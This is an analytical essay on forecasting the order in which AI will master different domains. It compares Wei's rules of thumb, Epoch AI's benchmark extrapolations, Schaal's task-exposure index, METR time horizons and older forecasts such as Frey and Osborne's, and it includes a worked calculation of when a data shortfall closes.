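Even after AI can do research, it will need records of how people do other jobs. Companies may refuse to share them, because private data often gives a firm its advantage and a model trained on that data could help its competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could train a separate model for each firm and promise not to use it elsewhere. It expects competition to push most firms into such deals, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of a burst of AI-driven progress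 in AI research. Where firms face little competition, or employees and customers object to sharing their records, AI could arrive later even if the work is easy to learn.

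## How are the inputs combined into a forecast?

To rank domains, a forecaster needs a rule for weighing one input against another, because a domain can be strong on one and weak on another, such as having plenty of data but no verifier. Published methods range from a few questions answerable in a minute to an index of more than 19,000 job tasks.

### Wei's rules of thumb

Jason Wei, who proposed the verifier's law, offered the simplest method in a talk to the Stanford AI Club. He had helped create OpenAI's o1 model before moving to Meta, as Kim (2025) notes in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, a blog post from an investment firm, lists his rules as five questions:

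- Is the task digital?
- Is it easy for people?
- Can AI get past limits that people have?
- Is data abundant?
- Is there a single objective measure of success?

The more often the answer is yes, the sooner AI should master the task. In Founder Collective's example, translation between the fifty or so most common languages gets five yeses, and AI does it well. Translation of Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada, gets a no only on data, and AI still struggles with it.

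Two other summaries of the talk, My Studies in the Age of AI's *AI in 2025* and *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, together give roughly this order:

| Wei's expectation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| AI is already strong | Competition mathematics and coding, translation between widely used languages |
| Very fast progress | Software development, and AI research, which AI might automate by 2027 |
| Slower progress | Translation of rare languages, robotics |
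| Probably very hard | Plumbing, hairdressing |

Wei joked that it was impossible for AI to plan an evening out that satisfied his girlfriend. The summaries come from other people's notes and don't quite agree, since one lists three rules and Founder Collective's lists five. AI research is the only item with a date.

The rule about how easy a task is for people fits this order badly. AI learned competition mathematics, which is hard for nearly everyone, well before an easy task like folding a towel, which it is still learning. The rules also have no weights, so a forecaster has to know which failures matter. Tlingit and competition mathematics each fail one question, but AI does competition mathematics well and Tlingit remains difficult for it.

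Wei did give one such rule: a shortage of data matters much less if a task has a single clear measure of success, because a model can then produce its own data. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, a page that collects several of his essays, he points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. AlphaEvolve doesn't need examples of good packings, because a computer can measure any packing it tries. The rule helps less with Tlingit, because the usual automatic measures of translation compare a program's output with human translations, which Tlingit lacks.

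In the same essay, Wei predicts that within the next few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions of the verifier's law. This prediction covers problems like the hexagons, but few whole domains.

### Epoch AI's forecasts for four scientific fields

Epoch AI's study *AI in 2030* combines a forecast of inputs with a forecast of scores. It starts with compute. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and five more years at the lower rate would multiply them by

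$$4^5 = 1{,}024$$

or about a thousand by 2030. Epoch AI then assumes that once AI has begun to improve on a benchmark, more compute will keep raising the score, and it extends the benchmark's past trend. The trend in scores supplies the date, and the forecast of inputs is the reason to think the trend will last.

Compute is a fairly weak predictor of scores. Differences in training compute account for only 45% of the variation between models on GPQA, a set of science questions. GPQA scores recently rose by about 14% for each tenfold increase in compute, which takes 17 to 20 months at the current rate of growth.

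| Field | Evidence | Forecast | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench (repairs to real programs) and RE-Bench (research engineering that takes hours) | AI solves SWE-bench in 2026 and RE-Bench in 2027 | Open-ended work may still need human supervision |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath (very hard problems with answers a program can check) | AI solves it as early as 2027 | The problems may not resemble mathematicians' work |
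| Molecular biology | PoseBusters (how a small molecule fits a protein) and ProtocolQA (questions about laboratory procedures) | AI solves PoseBusters within a few years and ProtocolQA by 2030 | Experiments and clinical trials stay slow |
| Weather | Accuracy compared with traditional forecasts | AI is already better from hours to weeks ahead and will keep improving | Rare events, and access to measurements |

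In software, the best score on SWE-bench was about 70% when Epoch AI wrote. Almost all its problems involve changing one or two files, so even a perfect score would show only that an AI could make small repairs. Evidence from real work was mixed. Of seven studies of programmers using AI, six found gains of 20% to 70%, while the seventh, arguably the most careful, found that AI slowed them down by 20%. Epoch AI concluded that AI agents would probably be able to do many of a programmer's everyday tasks by 2030, but was much less sure that they could build a large system from a general description.

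For mathematics, Epoch AI predicted at least a useful research assistant that sketches arguments, finds known results and turns informal proofs into ones a computer can check. It thought AI might prove substantial results alone before 2030. AI had improved rapidly on FrontierMath after several leading mathematicians stressed how difficult its hardest problems were. But many of the problems have numerical answers, which a program can sometimes reach by brute calculation, so the scores may overstate AI's skill at mathematical reasoning. Epoch AI expected a shortage of data in research mathematics. Some specialities have only a handful of papers, and these, like papers in other sciences, leave out failed attempts.

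Molecular biology shows how much AI's progress can vary between tasks in the same domain. AI already predicts the shapes of many single proteins, but its predictions of which proteins will bind to each other include many false positives. Even perfect predictions wouldn't bring medicines quickly. The drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development, so AI's current contributions are unlikely to reach patients by then.

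Longer and more detailed historical records would improve weather forecasting models, and so would more sensors reporting in real time. Someone has to pay for those sensors and sometimes get permission to install them. Rare weather events are among the hardest to forecast, just as rare situations are among the hardest for driverless cars to handle.

Epoch AI expects physical research to have advanced proportionally less than digital research by 2030, which agrees with Wei's first rule. The dates are a poor guide to the order in which AI will master domains. The dates of 2026 for software and 2027 for mathematics reflect different standards, because SWE-bench is closer to a programmer's job than FrontierMath is to a mathematician's. Epoch AI also knew of no systematic benchmark for proving new theorems, so it had no trend to extend for the most important part of mathematics.

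### Schaal's index of job tasks

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, gives the inputs explicit weights. He starts from Erdil's theory that AI will automate a task earlier if people vary widely at it and data is plentiful. He then scores more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations, taken from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. Three language models (GPT o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated each task 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with 2 the easiest to automate:

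- Performance variance (PV): how widely workers with the same training differ in speed or quality.
- Data abundance (DA): how many digital examples of the task exist.
- Tacit knowledge (TK): how little the task relies on judgement and experience that people can't easily put into words.
- Algorithmic gap (AG): how small the human brain's advantage is. Tasks that need touch, social understanding or creativity score low.

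The score of occupation $j$ is

$$E_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot 0.25\,(PV_i + TK_i + DA_i + AG_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is 2 if task $i$ is a core part of the job and 1 if it isn't. If a job has one core task that averages 1.5 and one minor task that averages 0.5, its score is (2 × 1.5 + 0.5)/3, or 1.17. Schaal also averages across the three language models.

| Highest scores | Lowest scores |
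|---|---|
| Online merchants | Riggers |
| Logistics analysts | Electrical power-line installers and repairers |
| Graphic designers | Rock splitters in quarries |
| Market research analysts | Refractory materials repairers |
| Pharmacy technicians | Oil and gas roustabouts |

Management, technical and scientific jobs score highest among the broad categories, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs score lowest. Pharmacy technicians are probably on the list by mistake. Gemini rated almost every job with "technician" in its title as easy to automate, and the three models disagreed about pharmacy technicians more than about any other occupation. Gemini also returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks, so many ratings come from the other two models alone.

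Schaal's index conflicts with Wei's rule that tasks easy for people are also easy for AI. The index gives extra points to tasks at which trained people differ widely, and many of those are hard. Schaal's approach fits competition mathematics better than Wei's does, but it fits noughts and crosses less well.

### Checking Schaal's scores

The models' instructions may have shaped the result. Schaal included example scores for each factor, such as a 2 on data for debugging software, a 0 on data for adjusting machinery by feel and sound, and a 0 on the algorithmic gap for plumbing. These match Erdil's predictions that software will come early and plumbing late, so a ranking with digital work at the top and manual work at the bottom partly repeats the instructions. Schaal acknowledges this risk but points out that no software job made the top five. Graphic designers also came third, although the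 instructions describe creativity as a human strength. He could measure the effect by running the models again with different examples or none.

The data score is a weak point too. It records a language model's impression of how many examples exist rather than a count, and it doesn't account for whether a developer could get them. Because the scale has only three points, two tasks could both score 2 even if one has a thousand times as many examples as the other.

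Schaal's main evidence that the index works is a correlation of 0.72 with an index by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 and human raters judge whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so each index accounts for about half the variation in the other. The correlation is good evidence that quite different instructions lead to similar scores. But neither index measures what AI has automated, and both rely on language models reading the same task descriptions, so they may share the same mistakes.

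Schaal also cites a finding that Eloundou's index correlates at more than 0.7 with how people use Microsoft's Copilot. His own index doesn't inherit that success. If two indices correlate at 0.72 and one of them correlates at 0.70 with use, the other's correlation with use, $r$, only has to satisfy

$$r \ge 0.72 \times 0.70 - \sqrt{(1-0.72^2)(1-0.70^2)} \approx 0.01$$

It could be almost zero or almost perfect.

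The index is negatively related to three well-known indices that predate modern language models, those of Frey and Osborne, Felten and colleagues, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In a regression on nine earlier measures, with the other eight held equal, occupations at the top of Frey and Osborne's scale score 0.16 lower than those at the bottom, while occupations at the top of Eloundou's scale score 0.50 higher. Schaal suggests that the pattern of automation has changed, which is plausible. But older indices often disagreed with each other. One based on patents and one based on AI benchmarks correlate at only 0.31, so disagreement with older indices is weak evidence about whether an index is right.

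The tacit knowledge factor has a plus sign because it measures the absence of tacit knowledge, which should make a task easier to automate. Under the instructions in Schaal's appendix, a task that takes years of experience scores 0 and one that a beginner can do scores 2. This also explains his findings on wages, since better-paid jobs need more tacit knowledge and therefore score lower on that factor.

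Anyone who reuses the scores has to remember that a high tacit knowledge score means little tacit knowledge. Suppose one task scores 0 on tacit knowledge and 2 on everything else, and another scores 0 on performance variance and 2 on everything else. Both average 1.5. A researcher who misread the tacit knowledge scale and reversed it would get an average of 2.0 for the first task and 1.0 for the second.

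The tacit-knowledge score also tends to move in the opposite direction from the other three, so equal weights let them cancel out. A task with abundant data that also requires a lot of experience gets a middling score, which doesn't show which factor will matter more. Schaal has published the scores for each task, so other researchers can use them unchanged in a few years to see which of the four factors best predicted what AI learned to do.

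### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure directly compares how much data a domain has with how much it needs, which Wei, Epoch AI and Schaal don't do. The example is an imaginary robot that clears restaurant tables, and all the figures are illustrative.

1. Fix the standard. The robot must clear 99% of tables without breaking anything or calling for help, which is taken to be an average waiter's record, and no technician may watch over it.
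2. Estimate the data required. In a pilot study, 10,000 hours of demonstrations leave the robot failing 10% of the time, and failures fall with data at an exponent of 1/3. Cutting failures tenfold, to 1%, takes $10^3$ or 1,000 times the data, which is 10 million hours.
3. Count the available data and its growth. Developers can obtain 80,000 hours of relevant demonstrations, and the total triples every year.
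4. Check for a verifier. A camera can tell whether a table is clear, but every attempt takes minutes and risks real plates, and no simulator is accurate enough. The robot can't replace demonstrations with practice.
5. Adjust for transfer. Developers also have 200,000 hours of video of people clearing tables. A small trial suggests that ten hours of it are worth one hour of demonstrations, which adds 20,000 hours and brings the total to 100,000.
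6. Calculate the wait and give a range.

If $R$ is the data required, $A$ the effective data available and $g$ its yearly growth, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(R/A)}{\ln g}$$

The robot needs 10 million hours of data and has 100,000, a hundredfold shortfall. The gap closes in 4.2 years if the data triples every year and in 6.6 years if it doubles. The table shows the results if the true requirement is a tenth of the estimate or ten times it.

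| Shortfall | Data triples every year | Data doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 10.0 years |

A tenfold error in the estimate of how much data the robot needs moves the date by 2.1 years at the faster growth rate and 3.3 at the slower one. Such errors are easy to make, because the robot needs ten times as much data if the true exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.33, and a tenth as much if it is 0.5. Exponents from real robot experiments vary more widely than that, so a fair forecast for this robot is between two and ten years.

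Even that range holds only if more data keeps helping. If the gripper drops 2% of wet glasses however well the robot is trained, the robot can't reach 99% success without a better gripper. A pilot study that stops at a 10% failure rate might not reveal the problem.

The growth rate also depends on what companies choose to spend. About 5,000 people working full time for a year could supply the missing 9.9 million hours. Depending on how much it wants the robot, a company could hire them and close the gap far sooner than the trend suggests, or never close it. The calculation therefore includes expert effort, along with the work of building a verifier.

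In a domain with a good verifier, the supply of practice data can grow with compute. At the four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for the largest training runs, a hundredfold shortfall closes in 2.9 to 3.3 years, provided that spending on the domain keeps pace. A forecaster should apply the same formula to training compute, where $R$ is the compute required and $A$ is the largest run a developer can afford. The robot needs both data and compute, so the forecast should use the later of the two dates.

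### Why the order is safer than the date

The procedure estimates when developers could train a system to a given standard, not whether anyone would then use it. A robot that clears tables perfectly may cost more than a waiter. Regulation may delay adoption in only some domains, as clinical trials delay medicines but nothing similar delays software. Adoption can also require people to change how they work. Epoch AI suggests that mathematicians might have to write more proofs in a form computers can check, to keep up with a large number of AI results that contain occasional errors.

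New algorithms cause trouble of a different kind, since they can lower the requirement itself. If a new method cuts it tenfold in every domain, all the dates are wrong but the order may survive. Suppose a second domain has a 10,000-fold shortfall and its data also triples every year. Its wait is 8.4 years, compared with 4.2 for the robot. After the tenfold cut, the waits are 6.3 and 2.1 years. When two domains' data grows at the same rate, the gap between their dates is

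$$t_2 - t_1 = \frac{\ln(S_2/S_1)}{\ln g}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the shortfalls. Any error that multiplies both shortfalls by the same amount cancels out.

Errors that affect only one domain don't cancel, so the predicted order is reliable only when the shortfalls are far apart. Suppose each estimate of a requirement has an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The chance that the true order is the reverse is then about 24% if one shortfall appears to be ten times the other, and about 8% if it appears to be a hundred times the other.

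When data grows at different rates in two domains, the same error in both estimated requirements can change which domain comes first. A domain with a hundredfold shortfall and data that doubles every year would wait 6.6 years. One with a thousandfold shortfall and data that triples every year would wait 6.3 years, so it would come first by a few months. If both requirements turn out to be ten times lower, the waits become 3.3 and 4.2 years, and the first domain leads instead. A forecaster should report such a pair as a tie.

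## Have past advances and past forecasts followed the inputs?

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross reviewed six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years in his Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*. For each advance, he counted how many years had passed since the key algorithm was first proposed and since the key dataset became available.

| Advance | Key algorithm | Age in years | Key dataset | Age in years |
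|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Readings of *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from the web and news pages | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
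| GoogLeNet sorts photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Over fifty Atari games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that researchers often had a good enough algorithm for years and lacked only the data. He thought that if this was true, prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs about tenfold.

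The gap between the two averages is less impressive than it looks. Subtracting each algorithm's age from the date of its advance shows that all six algorithms come from between 1983 and 1992, so the algorithm behind any advance of the 2010s was bound to be old. The first two algorithms in the table were 12 years old on average, and the last two were 24. Wissner-Gross also counted the age of most algorithms from their earliest ancestor, although five of the six programs used a later variant. GoogLeNet's network design, for example, was new in 2014, so counting from that design would give an age of zero.

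He also chose only successes, so a dataset that lay unused for decades could not appear in the table until somebody succeeded with it. The Protein Data Bank was 49 years old when AlphaFold 2 won its contest in 2020, and adding it raises the average age of the datasets from 2.7 years to 9.3. Researchers also build some datasets because they think a problem is ready to be solved. For the speech collection, for example, people read newspaper articles aloud so that programs could learn from the recordings. A short wait between such a dataset and a success may be due to good timing as much as to the data.

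The table has no column for compute. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about 5,800-fold in the 25 years between the introduction of convolutional networks and GoogLeNet. The graphics chips that improved computer vision around 2012 may explain GoogLeNet's success as well as the ImageNet dataset does. The Atari "dataset" is a simulator, which lets a program generate its own experience and receive a score. AlphaZero later learned chess without any grandmaster games. The review is good evidence that a new dataset or simulator often precedes a success by a few years, but it can't show how often one appears and no success follows.

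### Time horizons across domains

A better test would compare many domains at the same date, including some where AI does badly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* attempted this in July 2025. METR took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and used published scores to work out each model's 50% time horizon. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the chance of success is

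$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

where $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly and $\beta$ measures how quickly tasks get harder for the model as they get longer. On METR's own software tasks, $\beta$ is about 0.6 and guessing doesn't help. A model with a one-hour horizon then succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The same curve gives it an 80% success rate at 12 minutes and a 99% rate at only 18 seconds, although nobody has measured that end of the curve well.

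| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web page | 40–100 times shorter | About the same |
| Driving, with Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

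Time horizon isn't a useful measure for video because longer videos aren't much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Even in a long video, a question may depend on only a few moments.

AI performance at operating a computer lagged performance on software tasks by about two years. That fits the growth rates, since a horizon that doubles every four months closes a fiftyfold gap in 23 months. Driving is the exception, because its performance improves only 2.3-fold in two years, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

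Data explains part of this table. The web has plenty of code, proofs and science, but few recordings of people using office programs. Checkability explains less, because programs score both the computer-use tasks and the software tasks. Inaccurate mouse clicks may also matter. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, the developers traced 75% of failures to them. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read the underlying structure of the page, so inaccurate clicks aren't the whole explanation.

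A lack of data or expert effort doesn't explain the slow progress in driving, which had hundreds of millions of recorded miles and tens of billions of dollars. Its strict standard and rare, slow feedback are more plausible explanations, but the table has so few domains that several explanations fit equally well.

The selection of benchmarks also favors AI. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. People may also build benchmarks mostly in domains where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States, barely appear.

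### METR's 2026 updates

METR's later measurements concentrate on software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI models soon became too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period since 2019, though progress had sped up during it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

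In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

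METR had also added work that needs judgement, and the models did poorly on it. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Checkability is a more convincing explanation here than it was for operating a computer, because the same models did both the checkable work and the judgement work, and the two are in the same field or close to it. A lack of data could still be responsible, since records of research judgement are scarce.

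OpenAI's figures for its own research staff fit the pattern less well. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between August and October 2026 agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis, 43% of building research infrastructure and 25% of writing the software that serves models to users. A program can test serving software far more easily than it can judge a progress report, so checkability alone would predict more success with serving software than with communication. The software tasks may have been harder, and colleagues may forgive a clumsy report more readily than a server that crashes.

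### Robots in homes and factories

Robots do much better where people have prepared the space for them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a 2025 pilot at a BMW factory in South Carolina. A robot made by Figure moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had put up extra barriers and improved the factory's wireless network. Figure's newer system completed only 56% of its trials in unfamiliar homes.

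The American company 1X sells a home robot, NEO, for $20,000. It can do basic chores alone, and the owner can book a 1X employee to steer it through anything harder. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which a person in virtual-reality goggles controlled NEO's every movement. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Because it was slow and clumsy even under human control, more training data can't be the only thing household robots need. Epoch AI excludes remotely operated routines when it assesses autonomous robots, so it wouldn't count this trial.

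1X still wants the data. Each session with an employee helps train NEO's controller, and the company's founder describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy the robot in 2026 supply data from their homes. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, showed why a company would want such data by training versions of its household model, each with one source of data left out.

| Training data | Success on familiar tasks | Followed instructions in unfamiliar cases |
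|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 80% |
| No data from other types of robot | 67% | 67% |
| No data from many other homes and settings | 57% | 33% |

When trained without web pages and captions, the robot did familiar chores almost as well but was worse at following unfamiliar instructions. Recordings from many other places mattered most for both. This is stronger evidence that data matters than any comparison between domains, because the developers changed the data and kept the task the same.

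Robot hardware is getting cheaper quickly. The average price of humanoid robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also quotes the co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, who expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He has a commercial interest in making this forecast, but it can be checked soon.

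### Office work

Office work has plentiful text and no physical obstacles, yet AI still does it unreliably. ShellBench, a benchmark that draws on more than 10 million real interactions with AI agents, tests agents on personal errands involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three identical attempts at fewer than half the tasks. In one task, agents recommended paying the wrong bill, or the same bill twice, in 40% of attempts.

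OpenAI's researchers get more out of agents, and the results are improving fast. Between March and October 2026, the share of assignments that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour assignments and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such figures show how much benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. He estimates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer.

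METR's curve allows both an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a success rate of 46% on tasks of several hours. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of OpenAI's two ranges, the October rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

Much of the gap between benchmark and workplace comes from how METR times its tasks. It hires skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knew the work could be up to ten times faster. That would leave a gap of three to four times, which messy instructions and unclear goals could easily explain.

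### Scoring the forecasts made from inputs

Four sets of forecasts, by Wissner-Gross, Educating Silicon, Erdil and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, relied at least partly on inputs. In 2023, Steinhardt predicted what a large language model would be able to do in 2030. He combined projections of compute and data with recent trends in benchmark scores.

| Forecast | Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
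|---|---|---|---|
| Wissner-Gross, 2016 | In a few years AI might "complete standardized human examinations" | GPT-4 scored 86% on the exam questions of MMLU in 2023 | Right |
| Wissner-Gross, 2016 | AI might write long creative works at a human level, or pass the Turing test | The result depends on the readers and judges | Undecided |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | "Superhuman" coding by 2030 | Week-long tasks on METR's tests, but much less at work | Undecided |
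| Steinhardt, 2023 | Superhuman hacking by 2030 | METR's fast-growing horizons include cybersecurity tasks | Undecided |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | Better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems by 2030 | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | Undecided |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | Possibly superhuman protein engineering | Good predictions of shape, weaker ones of binding | Undecided |
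| Educating Silicon, 2023 | The gap in planning would be filled "very soon" | OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024 | Right |
| Educating Silicon, 2023 | Robot surgery might come sooner than its data suggests | Surgeons still control the da Vinci robot | Undecided |
| Erdil, 2024 | Software and abstract reasoning in mathematics and research come early | Fast progress where a program can check the result, poor research judgement | Right on software and mathematics, undecided on research |
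| Erdil, 2024 | Digital art, music and novels come early | No agreed measure of quality | Undecided |
| Erdil, 2024 | Substantial parts of senior management come early | Agents still fail at many everyday errands | Undecided |
| Erdil, 2024 | Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later | Robots still struggle with towels and beds | Right so far |

None of these forecasts is clearly wrong, partly because they are hard to prove wrong. Steinhardt's are for 2030, and Erdil predicted an order without dates. Wissner-Gross said only what machines might do if someone trained them on the right data.

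His forecast about exams also came true in a different way than he expected. He thought the world might already have the necessary algorithms and lack only the datasets. GPT-4 is based on the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, a year after his essay. Its developers did not need a special exam dataset on the scale he imagined, because most of the model's knowledge came from general text.

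Steinhardt's forecasts are the most useful because some specify a test. For mathematics, he imagined choosing five theorems at random from a combinatorics journal and giving them to a model and to the mathematicians at a large university. He gave the model a 50% chance of solving more of them than the median mathematician, and of being faster on those it solved. Olympiad problems are much closer to this test than to open-ended research, because someone has already stated what to prove. The forecast therefore looks on track. Hacking should also suit AI, because an attacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked. But METR mixes its cybersecurity tasks with ordinary software tasks, so its time horizon doesn't measure hacking alone.

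He also expected human researchers to keep choosing the direction of machine-learning research while AI ran the experiments. METR's results on judgement are consistent with that so far. He expected physical skills to take longer, because physical data is expensive to collect and people are better adapted to physical tasks. He gave a 40% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a detailed model Ferrari without help.

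Educating Silicon's best-known claim, that art would come before driving, shouldn't count as a forecast, because AI art already existed. Its remark about planning was a real forecast, and OpenAI's o1 fulfilled it about a year later by using more computation on difficult parts of an answer. That forecast came from noticing a missing algorithm rather than from counting data.

### Forecasts by other methods

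The best-known rival forecast is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations, based on ratings of how much each job needs perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. They thought computers would lack these abilities for another decade or two. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

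They were right about manipulation. They wrote that factories and warehouses suit robots better than homes, which are cluttered and full of irregular objects. The BMW pilot and NEO's troubles with the dishwasher support this.

They were wrong about many creative tasks. They thought the main obstacle was that people can't state their creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. InstructGPT's reward model learned from people's rankings instead, so nobody had to state those values. On social intelligence, they doubted that computers would manage even text conversations, which language assistants now handle easily. It is still unclear whether they were right about negotiation and care.

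Erdil says Frey and Osborne assumed that programmers would have to write out the rules for each task. Erdil quotes a sentence from their paper that states this assumption, but in the same chapter they also argue from the availability of data. They expected computers to move into "every non-routine task where big data becomes available", and wrote that large databases of code might eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs. They were right about this nine years before InstructGPT. They also thought algorithms could become safer drivers than people, which Waymo's record on ordinary city streets supports. But they went too far in claiming that it was already possible to automate almost any other task given enough data, because much of the later progress also needed new algorithms.

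The 47% figure is a poorer guide than these arguments. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the statistical model sometimes contradicted its training labels. The researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave that job a 94% chance of automation. *Behind the headline number* finds several major problems in the method, above all the subjective decision that whole occupations could be automated.

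*Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the think tank ITIF, argued that productivity growth had been weak since 2013 and that an AI that draws pictures can't lay carpet. The point about carpet still holds. But the paper came out 11 years before the end of the forecast period, and job and productivity figures don't measure what machines can do.

Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, published a table in 2016 of what AI could then do. Erdil observes that it doesn't mention answering questions, reading comprehension, making images, programming or mathematics. Ng was describing the present, and anyone who used his table as a forecast for 2025 would have been badly wrong. Erdil similarly criticizes economists who described AI as a "prediction machine" and didn't foresee programs that write and draw. He is a little hard on them, since a language model does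 write by predicting the next token.

The results of expert surveys depend heavily on the question. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level ability a century or more away. Nobody can check that forecast yet, and it does not predict which domains AI will master first.

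Forecasters on Metaculus instead predicted dates for individual milestones. In 2023, their median forecast for an AI gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad was 2028. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the forecast was about three years too late, even though the event was only two years away. Knowing that AI will master a domain early evidently doesn't help much in predicting the date.

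### Better, or only later?

The input-based forecasts have a better record than most of their rivals, but three of the four sets had the advantage of coming after ChatGPT, when it was already obvious that AI was good at language and bad at manual tasks. Frey and Osborne wrote before neural networks had shown much skill at language.

In December 2024 a forecaster could have produced the same order as Erdil's lists without considering evolution or data, by predicting that AI would soon master whatever it was already best at. Software, mathematics and digital art would have come first and plumbing last. Erdil's reasoning may be correct, but its success so far doesn't distinguish it from this much simpler rule. His forecast about senior management would be a better test, because AI showed little sign of managing companies in 2024.

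Comparing Wissner-Gross with Ng is fairer because both wrote in 2016. Wissner-Gross's thoughts about writing, exams and conversation were a much better guide to the next ten years than Ng's list. But Wissner-Gross named only three abilities, and only what he said about exams can be scored with any confidence.

The other comparison is between two predictions in Frey and Osborne's paper. They expected, based on an argument from data, that programs would write code, and they expected creative work to resist automation because people must first specify what they want. The prediction based on data was more accurate. Their forecast about manipulation also came true, but it rested mostly on the engineering problems of robots.

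Surgery may provide a cleaner test, because two input-based forecasts disagree about it. Educating Silicon suggested that AI might master surgery early if operations are uniform enough, whereas Erdil expects progress to be delayed because surgery requires dexterity. If a robot can do routine prostate operations alone before another can do an ordinary mechanic's work, data and uniformity will have been a better guide than dexterity.
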